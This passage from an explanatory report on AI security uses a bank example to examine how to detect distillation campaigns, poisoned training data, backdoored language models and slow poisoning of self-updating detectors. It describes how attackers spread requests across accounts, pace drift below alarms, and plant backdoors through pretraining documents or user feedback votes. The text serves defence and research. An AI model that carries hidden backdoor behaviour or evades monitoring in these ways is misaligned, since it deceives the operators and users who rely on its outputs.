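Grouping accounts can reveal these campaigns. Suppose 400 accounts each ask the bank's assistant 25 questions a day. A daily limit of 200 questions per account would never take effect, but together the accounts collect 10,000 answers a day. The bank can look for such a group in four steps:

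1. It records the attributes that accounts might share, such as a payment card, device, network address or sign-up date.
2. It removes names and numbers from the prompts and compares the remaining wording. Blacklight's method can be adapted for this, with hashes of short runs of words instead of stretches of an image.
3. It links accounts that share several of these signs, and checks whether they are active at the same times or take over from one another.
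4. It adds up the requests from each linked group and applies its limits to the total.

OpenAI's investigators used prompt wording in this way. They found the first 4,000 users through one extraction pattern, and similar prompts then led them to related activity in a group of more than 15,000, according to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*. Prompt wording would have been less useful against the requests Moonshot forwarded, because real customers had written them for their own purposes. Shared accounts and networks would have been better evidence in that case.

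A burst of rejected requests can also give early warning of an attack. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences blocked most of them, but the company used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. An alert triggered by the rejections could have come before the company extracted most of the data.

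The agencies also recommend monitoring for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, use far more than expected for their subscription, or send as much traffic as a large company. They want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, because an attacker who divides requests among several of them may look like a small customer to each one.

Looking for patterns across requests doesn't work if the attacker buys the answers from someone else. Anthropic reports that resellers often save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. The customers had their own reasons for asking, and the sale leaves no trace in Claude's logs. Stolen keys cause a related problem because the attacker's requests appear under an honest company's name.

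### Honest users who look like attackers

Each sign of coordination has innocent explanations. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, and a company may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card. Researchers who test a language model send thousands of similar prompts and often ask it to explain its reasoning. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, so stricter checks on those groups will also affect their honest members.

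The bank itself would look suspicious to its supplier because it sends a million requests a day on a narrow range of subjects, each beginning with the same standing instructions. The supplier can't distinguish it from a company collecting training data by volume and repetition alone. But the supplier knows the bank's identity, and the bank has little reason to spread its traffic over hundreds of accounts under different names. Concealment is therefore better evidence of extraction than volume is. Still, some developers open extra accounts just to get around usage limits, which may break the supplier's rules but isn't extraction.

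Grouping also links some unrelated accounts by chance. A set of 100,000 accounts contains about 5 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million shared enough signs to be linked, the software would create 5,000 false links. One false link can join two large groups, so an investigator should check what connects the groups before acting against every member.

Heavy users are also likely to have some requests wrongly blocked when the detector blocks requests individually. In October 2026, Anthropic described protections for Claude's reasoning that it had introduced gradually, including a two-stage classifier. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a claimed false positive rate below 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63 percent chance that at least one is blocked, if the errors are independent. Clubic's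 *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the user receives no answer.

### How well the newest defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods have reduced data harvesting by about 90 to 99 percent. Clubic notes that the estimate comes from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will last. The estimate also covers only the extraction Anthropic notices, so an attacker who found an undetected route would make the defence look more successful than it is.

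OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports tests in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent for reasoning produced in the current request. These tests don't depend on noticing real attackers, but OpenAI ran them itself, and future attackers may use methods that its automated ones did not try.

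Both companies concentrate on hidden reasoning because it is especially useful for training. In an internal OpenAI study of cybersecurity skills, models trained on exact reasoning generally did better than models trained on summaries of it. The protections don't prevent anyone from training on the final answers, which paying customers have to receive. The companies therefore still need to detect coordinated accounts. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

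### Blocking, slowing, degrading or watching

Blocking a group of suspected accounts stops the loss immediately, but it also shows the attacker that they have been detected. Chen and colleagues suggest banning an account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query raised the alert. Even so, the attacker may have other accounts ready. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

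When the evidence is uncertain, slowing the group down is a better first response than closing its accounts. If the bank limited the 400 accounts to 1,000 answers a day in total, collecting a million answers would take 1,000 days instead of 100. An honest customer caught in the group would have to wait or call the bank, but would not lose the account.

The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected attackers to make the data less useful for training. *D-ADD* points out, however, that slightly changing a classifier's probabilities gives almost no protection if the attacker uses only the most likely class. The agencies also say that the accused companies test the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. Above all, an honest customer wrongly flagged by the detector would unknowingly receive worse answers. A bank should never alter fee information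 or payment advice in this way, but it can safely reveal less by replacing exact fraud scores with a plain decision.

Watching an attack before stopping it gives investigators time to find the rest of the group and learn what the attacker wants. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But the attacker keeps every answer collected in the meantime. Watching makes most sense when each additional answer does little harm and the staff have set a limit at which they will step in.

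A bank can hold a suspicious card payment and ask the customer to confirm it in the app. This is better than letting the payment through and watching what follows, because any test payment may itself be a theft. Confirming takes an honest customer a minute, and it stops a thief who has only the card details from testing more payments.

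## Detecting poisoned data and backdoored models before release

The detectors described so far monitor a system in service. They can't find a backdoor until someone sends the trigger, because the model behaves normally until then. Before release, a team can inspect the training data and the finished weights, and run tests that take hours and would be too slow for live requests.

Teams usually start with the cheapest checks. The table lists them in that order and shows which ones the bank can run itself.

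| Check | What it needs | Fraud classifier | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and signature | Records of origin | Yes | Supplier's statement only |
| Duplicates and outliers | Training data | Yes | No |
| Label consistency | Labelled training data | Yes | No |
| Comparison with a trusted earlier model | Both models and some test inputs | Yes | Yes, by sending queries |
| Search for triggers | Usually the weights | Yes | No |
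| Inspection of activations | The weights | Yes, if it is a neural network | No |

### Checking the training data

The bank first checks where each batch of data came from and whether its hash matches the signed manifest. A match shows only that nobody has changed the batch since the manifest was signed. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, also recommend keeping a history of changes to each dataset, which might show, for example, that one employee relabelled 300 payments on a Sunday night.

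Next, software looks for near-duplicates. An attacker usually has to repeat a pattern before a model learns it, so planted examples may closely resemble each other. Legitimate subscription payments do too, so the bank needs a second sign of poisoning, such as 200 near-identical payments coming from accounts that all opened in the same week. Software can also search for outliers, which are payments unlike any others, but most of these will be legitimate, such as a customer buying a boat.

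To check labels, the software finds the most similar examples and compares their labels. If 19 of the 20 payments most like a given one are fraudulent but it is labelled "honest", an analyst should look at it. Marshall and colleagues describe an attack this might catch, in which someone submits antivirus software as malware so that a classifier learns to block it. The check fails when the planted examples have correct labels. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tests a "clean-label" backdoor of this kind, which makes a language model comply with harmful requests. At the bank, a fraudster's undisputed payments are all labelled "honest", so comparing them with each other shows no mismatch.

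### How spectral signatures reveal planted examples

A trigger may be a tiny part of an input, so a planted example can look ordinary among the raw data. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked inside the trained network instead. If the network has learned to react to a trigger, its activations should differ when the trigger is present. Their method has six steps:

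1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, run each through the model, and record the activations of a late layer. This list of numbers, *R*(*x*ᵢ), is the example's representation.
3. Calculate the mean representation *R̂* and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.
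5. Give each example the score ((*R*(*x*ᵢ) − *R̂*) · *v*)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and retrain.

To see why this works, suppose a share ε of the examples are planted and their average representation lies a distance Δ from the honest average. This gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line joining the two averages. If the added variance is large compared with the natural variance, *v* points along that line. The overall mean lies close to the honest average because most examples are honest. When 5 percent are planted, their average is 19 times as far from the overall mean as the honest average is, so the planted examples get the highest scores.

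In Tran and colleagues' experiments, the method removed many, and often all, of the planted examples. After retraining, the error rate on inputs with the trigger was within 1 percent of a clean network's.

The method depends on a clear gap between how the network represents planted images and clean ones, and some attacks leave almost none. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on 100 planted images that the network represented much like clean ones. The testers specified which class to search and let the method flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the planted ones, and at best it found about half.

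### The study of 250 poisoned documents

Language models first learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1 percent, an enormous amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The largest learned from about 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

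The researchers tried to plant a harmless backdoor that would make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest.

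The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two further experiments. In one, a model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the team fine-tuned finished chat models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

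Anthropic limits the main finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The study leaves open whether an attacker would need more documents to teach complex behavior, such as making an agent take a harmful action only in certain situations. It also tested no model above 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison depends on the model's size and on how far training has progressed, so the number needed is unlikely to be 250 documents for every model.

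It is also unclear whether such backdoors would survive in a finished product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites the study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that they survive later training, but that study reports that its pretraining backdoors did not, and that it did not test realistic safety training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured a different kind of poison, which makes a model favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 percent.

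### Why a fixed count defeats filters based on shares

Suppose a developer uses a filter that flags any odd pattern appearing in more than 0.01 percent of its training documents. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest model in the study was trained on about 155 million documents. The filter would miss any pattern that appears in fewer than about 15,500 of them, and the attacker needs only 250. If the developer doubles its training data, the filter's threshold doubles to about 31,000 documents, but the attacker still needs only about 250.

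Reading a random sample doesn't help much either. A team that reads 10,000 documents has about a 30 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document in the smallest model's data, but only a 1.6 percent chance in the largest model's. Spectral signatures also become less effective as the poisoned share shrinks, because the variance that the planted examples add is proportional to their share. To stand out, the planted group has to be about 4.6 standard deviations from the average of the clean examples at a share of 5 percent, and nearly 800 at 0.00016 percent.

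If the developer lowers the limit to 250 documents, the filter will also flag many product names and legal phrases, so it needs to combine the count with other evidence. For example, it could look for a rare phrase that appears in a few hundred documents, always before abnormal text, on websites registered in the same month. This would probably catch the gibberish, but a backdoor taught through ordinary-looking prose would be harder to spot.

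If the bank processes a million payments a day, 250 planted payments make up less than 0.001 percent of its 30-day training window. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough to plant a backdoor in a fraud classifier, or that that many are needed.

### Comparing the new model with an older one

Before the bank installs a new checkpoint, it can compare its outputs with those of an older classifier it trusts on the same payments. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect a backdoor, because a backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests on one of their backdoored models, and every score was within one percentage point of the original model's.

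The bank should therefore look at individual decisions, especially payments that the old model would block and the new one accepts. These payments may share a feature, such as a merchant or an unusual amount. The comparison works only if some of the payments contain the trigger, so the newest training data is a good place to look. If an attacker has planted examples there, they contain the trigger, and a model trained before they were added has not learned to accept them.

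An attacker who has been planting examples for months may have affected the older model too. The bank can also send a fixed set of questions to each new version of the rented language model, but the bank will see many harmless changes in wording and will miss any backdoor whose trigger isn't in the questions.

### Searching for triggers with Microsoft's scanner

Trigger search, or trigger inversion, looks for a fragment that changes a model's output in the same way regardless of the rest of the input. This is feasible for a classifier with two possible answers. It is harder for a language model, which may have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and therefore about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Some backdoors are even harder to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one that needs two phrases, one in the standing instructions and one in the user's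 message.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the team noticed that backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples. The scanner they built at Microsoft works in four steps.

The scanner tries to make the model leak its training data by giving it only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and letting it continue. It repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs.

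To find repeated strings, the method groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings.

**Scoring the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It places each piece *x* before a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates

*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ*L*ₐₜₜₙ + δ*L*ₑₙₜ + ζ*L*_div],

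where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A low total suggests a trigger. The three terms measure different signals:

- *L*ₐₜₜₙ measures attention, the calculation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the prompt's tokens draw little on the trigger's tokens, as if the model processed the trigger separately.
- *L*ₑₙₜ measures entropy, the randomness of the output. It falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer.
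- *L*_div measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. It falls when the candidate makes that answer improbable.

The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates by adding each one to simple questions that have different answers. If the answers become nearly identical, it reports a backdoor. For models that write code, it reports a backdoor if adding a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure programs.

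The search doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor.

### How well the scanner performed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

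| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that gives a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

With only 13 clean models, the result is consistent with an actual false alarm rate as high as about 21 percent. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The paper gives false alarm results only for the test of similar answers, not for the test of insecure code.

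The backdoors may also have been easy to leak because the team planted them by fine-tuning on datasets in which half the examples were poisoned. The models therefore saw far more poison than one in a million tokens. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked a different backdoor, which reacts to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only 1 of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to it. That experiment tested only the assumption that models leak their poison, without the scanner's special prompts or later steps.

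Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the main limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so the bank can't use it on a model that it rents. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The team tested it only on language models, not on ones that also handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near matches of its trigger.

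The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger, but whoever writes the tests for its last step must have some idea of the harm. Suppose a backdoor makes an assistant replace one account number in an otherwise normal answer. The two existing tests would miss it, because answers to different questions would still differ and none would contain insecure code. Someone would have to write a third test to catch it.

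### Inspecting activations

Researchers can also look for a backdoor in the model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations into simpler patterns called features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so disabling it may leave the backdoor working.

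Simpler probes also work well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99 percent, when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger.

A probe can detect a trigger only if the trigger is in the input, and before release the team usually has no such input. The probe may be more useful in service, where the attacker eventually has to send the trigger.

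### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who trains the model has much more power than one who only plants data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that such an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. A test *D* is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the length of the attacker's secret key. The theorem says that for every such test,

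|Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*),

where negl(*n*) is a number that shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other such fraction. The test therefore does hardly better than guessing.

The theorem has two versions. One uses digital signatures and applies to any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who are limited to querying the model. The altered model answers like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can make. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, and cryptographers assume that no efficient program can do this. Someone with the weights might still find the part of the model that checks signatures.

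The other version hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It covers a narrower class of models, which first transform each input using random numbers and then learn weights for the results. The attacker uses the agreed data and training program but tampers with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from properly generated ones. The proof doesn't cover the ordinary training of a modern language model, but it shows that a perfect general scanner is impossible if the assumptions hold.

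### What a defender can still do

**Controlling the supply chain.** The theorem assumes that the attacker controls training or its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who can only poison labelled data can't achieve the same secrecy, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately as the attacker's.

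Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the attacker and the defender succeeded when the secret trigger rule was easy to learn, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. This result applies to working out the rule from examples, not to detecting that a backdoor exists. Before release, the bank has no such examples, but it can train its own classifier and have two departments each supply half of the random seed, the number that determines all the other random numbers used in training. An auditor can then repeat the training and compare the weights.

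**Retraining.** Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors and one method made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more specialised method improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. The bank could also retrain its classifier from new random weights. This would discard anything an attacker wrote into the old weights, but the new model would still learn any poison left in the data.

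**Neutralising a backdoor without finding it.** Suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule *f*, and that addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. For any input *x* and random number *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

The defender gives the model *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*. Each is completely random on its own, so the attacker can't choose what the model receives. If the backdoor changes the answers to one input in a million, the combined answer is wrong at most about twice in a million, even when *x* contains the trigger. This works only when the correct answers have such a simple mathematical structure, which fraud lacks. Adding random numbers to a payment also doesn't produce a meaningful payment, so the bank can't use this method and still needs customers to confirm payments.

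### What a clean scan means

Suppose 1 percent of the models a team might download contain a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 6 of the 47 backdoors in its tests. If all backdoors were like those, and false alarms were rare, a clean scan would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1 percent to about 0.13 percent. If the scanner couldn't detect half of all backdoors, and the other half were like those in the tests, the probability would fall only to about 0.57 percent. Nobody knows what proportion the scanner can't detect, so the team can't justify a single figure for the remaining risk.

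It can give the scanner's name and version, the date of the scan, and the hash of the file in which the scanner found no working trigger. It should add which kinds of backdoor the scanner has detected in tests, and how often. It can't say that the model has no backdoor. The statement covers only that file, so the bank would need a new scan for each night's fraud classifier.

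## Detecting attacks when the system keeps learning

Between backdoor scans of the fraud classifier, the bank's staff rely largely on anomaly detection, which flags whatever differs from the baseline. This works well against sudden changes. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals began mining the currency on Google's cloud servers. Google's anomaly detector caught them because the servers' resource use changed drastically, as Bursztein recounts in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018).

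Slow attacks on a model that keeps learning are much harder to detect because the baseline shifts with the attack, legitimate changes trigger the same alarms, the detector often learns from the same tainted data as the model, and the true labels arrive late.

### A baseline that moves with the attack

Suppose the bank tracks one feature, such as the amount, in a random sample of 10,000 payments a day. An attacker raises that feature's average by 0.005 standard deviations a day so that large fraudulent payments will eventually look ordinary.

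The bank compares today's average with yesterday's by calculating a z-score, which is the difference divided by the typical size of a chance difference. For two samples of 10,000, a chance difference is typically √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0141 standard deviations. The attack shifts the average by 0.005 standard deviations a day, so the expected z-score is 0.005/0.0141 ≈ 0.35. An alarm set to go off on 5 percent of ordinary days would go off on about 6.4 percent of days during the attack, an increase nobody would notice.

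If the bank had saved a day's sample 30 days earlier and compared today's average with that sample's average, the shift would be 0.15 standard deviations and the expected z-score about 10.6. The table also shows an attacker who moves at one-fifth the speed.

| Reference for today's sample | Expected z-score at 0.005 a day | Expected z-score at 0.001 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 0.35 | 0.07 |
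| Average of the previous 30 days | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| One day, frozen 30 days ago | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| One day, frozen 100 days ago | 35 | 7.1 |

The rolling 30-day average detects the faster attack, but the z-score never rises above the value in the table because the average moves with the attack, staying a fixed distance behind it. With a frozen reference, the z-score grows every day the attack continues. An attacker who knows the length of the rolling window can choose a pace that stays below the alarm threshold for years.

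### Honest drift raises the same alarm

A z-score of 10.6 shows that the average has moved, but not why. Prices may have risen, or customers may have started paying for their holidays. Larger samples don't help to identify the cause. If the bank measured a million payments a day instead of 10,000, a harmless change of 0.005 standard deviations from one day to the next would give a z-score of 3.5.

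Poisoning and ordinary drift look alike statistically because a poisoning attack is itself a kind of drift. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* describes this drift as the result of an attacker adding carefully chosen harmless samples until the range of data the detector classifies as normal has shifted far enough to include the real attack.

The bank can learn more by checking which payments changed. The average rises by 0.15 standard deviations if all payments rise by that amount, as they might with inflation, or if 5 percent of payments rise by 3 standard deviations and the rest stay the same. The median also rises by 0.15 in the first case, but by only about 0.07 in the second if the distribution is bell-shaped. If the median rises less than the average, an analyst can check whether the unusual payments come from a few accounts, or from accounts that all opened in the same month.

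This evidence can at most suggest an attack. Introducing a new type of student account could cause a legitimate change among 5 percent of customers, and a patient attacker could spread small changes over thousands of accounts.

### How far an attacker can drag a detector

A detector that never updated would eventually flag almost everything, so operators retrain their detectors too, often on the same data as the model. If the bank retrained an anomaly detector on the last 30 days of payments, the detector would learn to treat the attacker's payments as normal on the same night as the fraud classifier. A simpler model that the bank uses to cross-check the classifier's scores would have the same problem, so both would score the attacker's payments as legitimate.

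Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much an attacker can gain when one simple detector keeps learning. The detector represents each item as a point, stores the average of the normal points as a centre *c*, and flags any new point farther than a radius *r* from the centre. It updates the centre using only the points it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point that currently lies outside the radius.

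The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its data, and can add points but not change existing ones. It also assumes that the original data were clean and that the radius never changes. The attacker's best move is then always to send a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves slightly towards the target. Let *a* be a unit vector in that direction, and *D*ᵢ the distance the centre has moved after *i* new points, measured in radii.

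**Fixed memory.** Suppose the detector always holds *n* points, so each new one has a weight of 1/*n*. To make room, it removes the equivalent of one average point. If every new point comes from the attacker, the centre moves to

*c* + (1/*n*)((*c* + *ra*) − *c*) = *c* + (*r*/*n*)*a*.

Each point therefore moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, and *D*ᵢ = *i*/*n* grows linearly. Removing a random point gives the same result on average. If the detector removes its oldest point, as the bank's 30-day window does, the centre moves faster because the honest points leave first. By the time the attacker has replaced the whole memory, the centre has moved about 1.7 radii instead of 1.

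**Growing memory.** If the detector keeps every point, each new one counts for less. Again assuming that all new points come from the attacker,

*D*ᵢ ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*),

so moving the centre by *D* radii takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points. The distance grows only logarithmically, which makes large moves very expensive. But new honest data count for less too, so the detector gradually stops adapting to real changes, which was the reason for updating it.

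**A limited share of the data.** Now suppose the memory is fixed, and each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν. Otherwise it comes from honest users, whose average is still the original centre, and the detector accepts all their points. An attacker's point moves the centre forward by 1/*n*, while an honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, which gives a ceiling of *D* = ν/(1 − ν). The expected distance after *i* points is

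E(*D*ᵢ) = (1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/*n*)^*i*) · ν/(1 − ν).

On average, the centre never passes the ceiling, however long the attack lasts. The table applies these results to a detector with an initial memory of 1,000 points.

| Distance to move the centre | Points needed, fixed memory | Points needed, growing memory | Share the attacker must exceed if honest data keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 197 | 15% |
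| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 | 75% |

For short distances, the growing memory offers hardly any extra protection, and real attacks may need only short distances. In the 2010 version of their paper, Kloft and Laskov trained a detector on 1,000 real web requests and found that 20 known attacks on web servers lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside its boundary. The attacker would therefore need between 5.5 and 15 percent of the traffic, depending on the attack. A simulation of one attack agreed well with the theory. The calculated minimum share was 15.2 percent, and the attack succeeded with 16 percent but failed with 14.

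The assumption that the detector accepts all honest points breaks down if the attack goes well. Once the centre has moved far enough, some honest points fall outside the radius, and the attacker supplies a larger share of the points that remain. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a guard. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, the operator restores a safe version and stops the updates. The ceiling then becomes

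(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For an attacker with 5 percent of the data and a guard set at 0.5 percent, this is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 in the simpler calculation. The proof also requires the honest data to be symmetric around the original centre in the direction of the attack.

If the bank handles a million payments a day, 5 percent is 50,000, which would be hard to hide. But a bank might well keep a separate centre for each type of merchant, and for a type with 400 payments a day, 5 percent is only 20. The ceiling also depends on the honest average, so if honest payments drift towards the target, the ceiling moves with them.

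These percentages don't apply to other learning systems. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes email filter useless with access to 1 percent of its training messages. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in language models depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The share probably matters less for backdoors because clean data rarely contain the trigger and so do little to counteract it, whereas they pull a common average back towards its old position.

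### An early defence with robust statistics

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied the poisoning of a more complex detector in *Antidote* (2009). The detector monitored traffic on the large networks that carry data between cities. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which normal traffic varies most, and treated traffic that departed from those directions as anomalous. An attacker can add traffic, a little more each week, until the detector treats variation in the direction of the planned attack as normal.

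Rubinstein and colleagues developed an alternative that uses robust statistics, which a small group of extreme values can't move far. For example, suppose 5 percent of the measurements on a network link are 10 standard deviations too high because an attacker added traffic. The standard deviation rises to 2.4 times its normal value, but the median distance from the median, a robust measure of spread, rises by only about 6 percent.

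At the bank, such a measure would reduce the influence of a few extreme payments. It would be less effective against payments placed just inside the normal range, as in Kloft and Laskov's attack, and slow to reflect a legitimate change in a small group of customers' behavior.

### Labels that arrive too late

The surest sign of an attack on the fraud classifier is a rise in missed fraud, but the bank learns about missed fraud only when customers report it. If reports are spread evenly over the 45 days after a payment, then at any time the bank knows about only a third of the missed frauds in its 30-day training window. The other two thirds are labeled "honest", so the classifier learns to accept similar payments. A third of all missed frauds leave the window before anyone reports them.

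The same delay distorts the bank's measurements. If the bank calculates yesterday's accuracy this morning, it counts nearly every missed fraud as a correct decision. An attack that doubles missed fraud could therefore leave measured accuracy almost unchanged for days, while the classifier trains on the results every night.

The bank could phone a random sample of customers to ask about payments it accepted. But if one accepted payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, staff would have to check an average of 1,000 payments to find one fraud. The method works better for checking a suspicious group of payments that another detector has found.

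### What Tay learned

In 2016, Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Tay is often cited as a system that attackers taught to misbehave, but what it learned is less certain. Microsoft's first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), suggested that learning was involved: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

A news report in the AI Incident Database disputes how much Tay had learned. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, and the report found that many of the worst were copies of what users had just written, because Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me". But some offensive tweets were not copies. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". Another report in the database cites this answer as evidence that Tay had absorbed some of its users' language.

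The evidence is weak because the answer could also have come from text Microsoft used to train Tay before the launch. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but, as PCWorld noted, didn't explain how it worked. Removing the repeat function would have fixed the problem if users had only exploited that function, but if Tay had learned from them, Microsoft would also have needed to discard what Tay had learned. Outsiders would need Microsoft's records of what Tay trained on, and when, to tell whether it learned from users.

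### Attacks through ratings and reports

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report that a message is or isn't spam. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse work at Google, writes that spammers regularly report huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind. He doesn't say how many false reports there were or how much they changed the filter, so we can't tell from his account how well the method works.

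Language models can be open to the same attack when their developers train them on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access can change a model's behaviour for everyone. A model's answers vary randomly, so the same prompt will sometimes produce one that suits the attacker. The attacker votes for those answers and against the others, and later training makes the favoured answers more likely. In experiments, the attack taught models false facts and invented financial news, and made them write less secure code.

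Each vote looks like ordinary feedback on its own, so a detector would have to examine many votes together, for instance to find an account that repeats similar prompts and always rewards the same claim. One user's votes have less effect when the developer collects ratings from millions of people and limits how much each person's ratings count.

### The GPT-4o rollback

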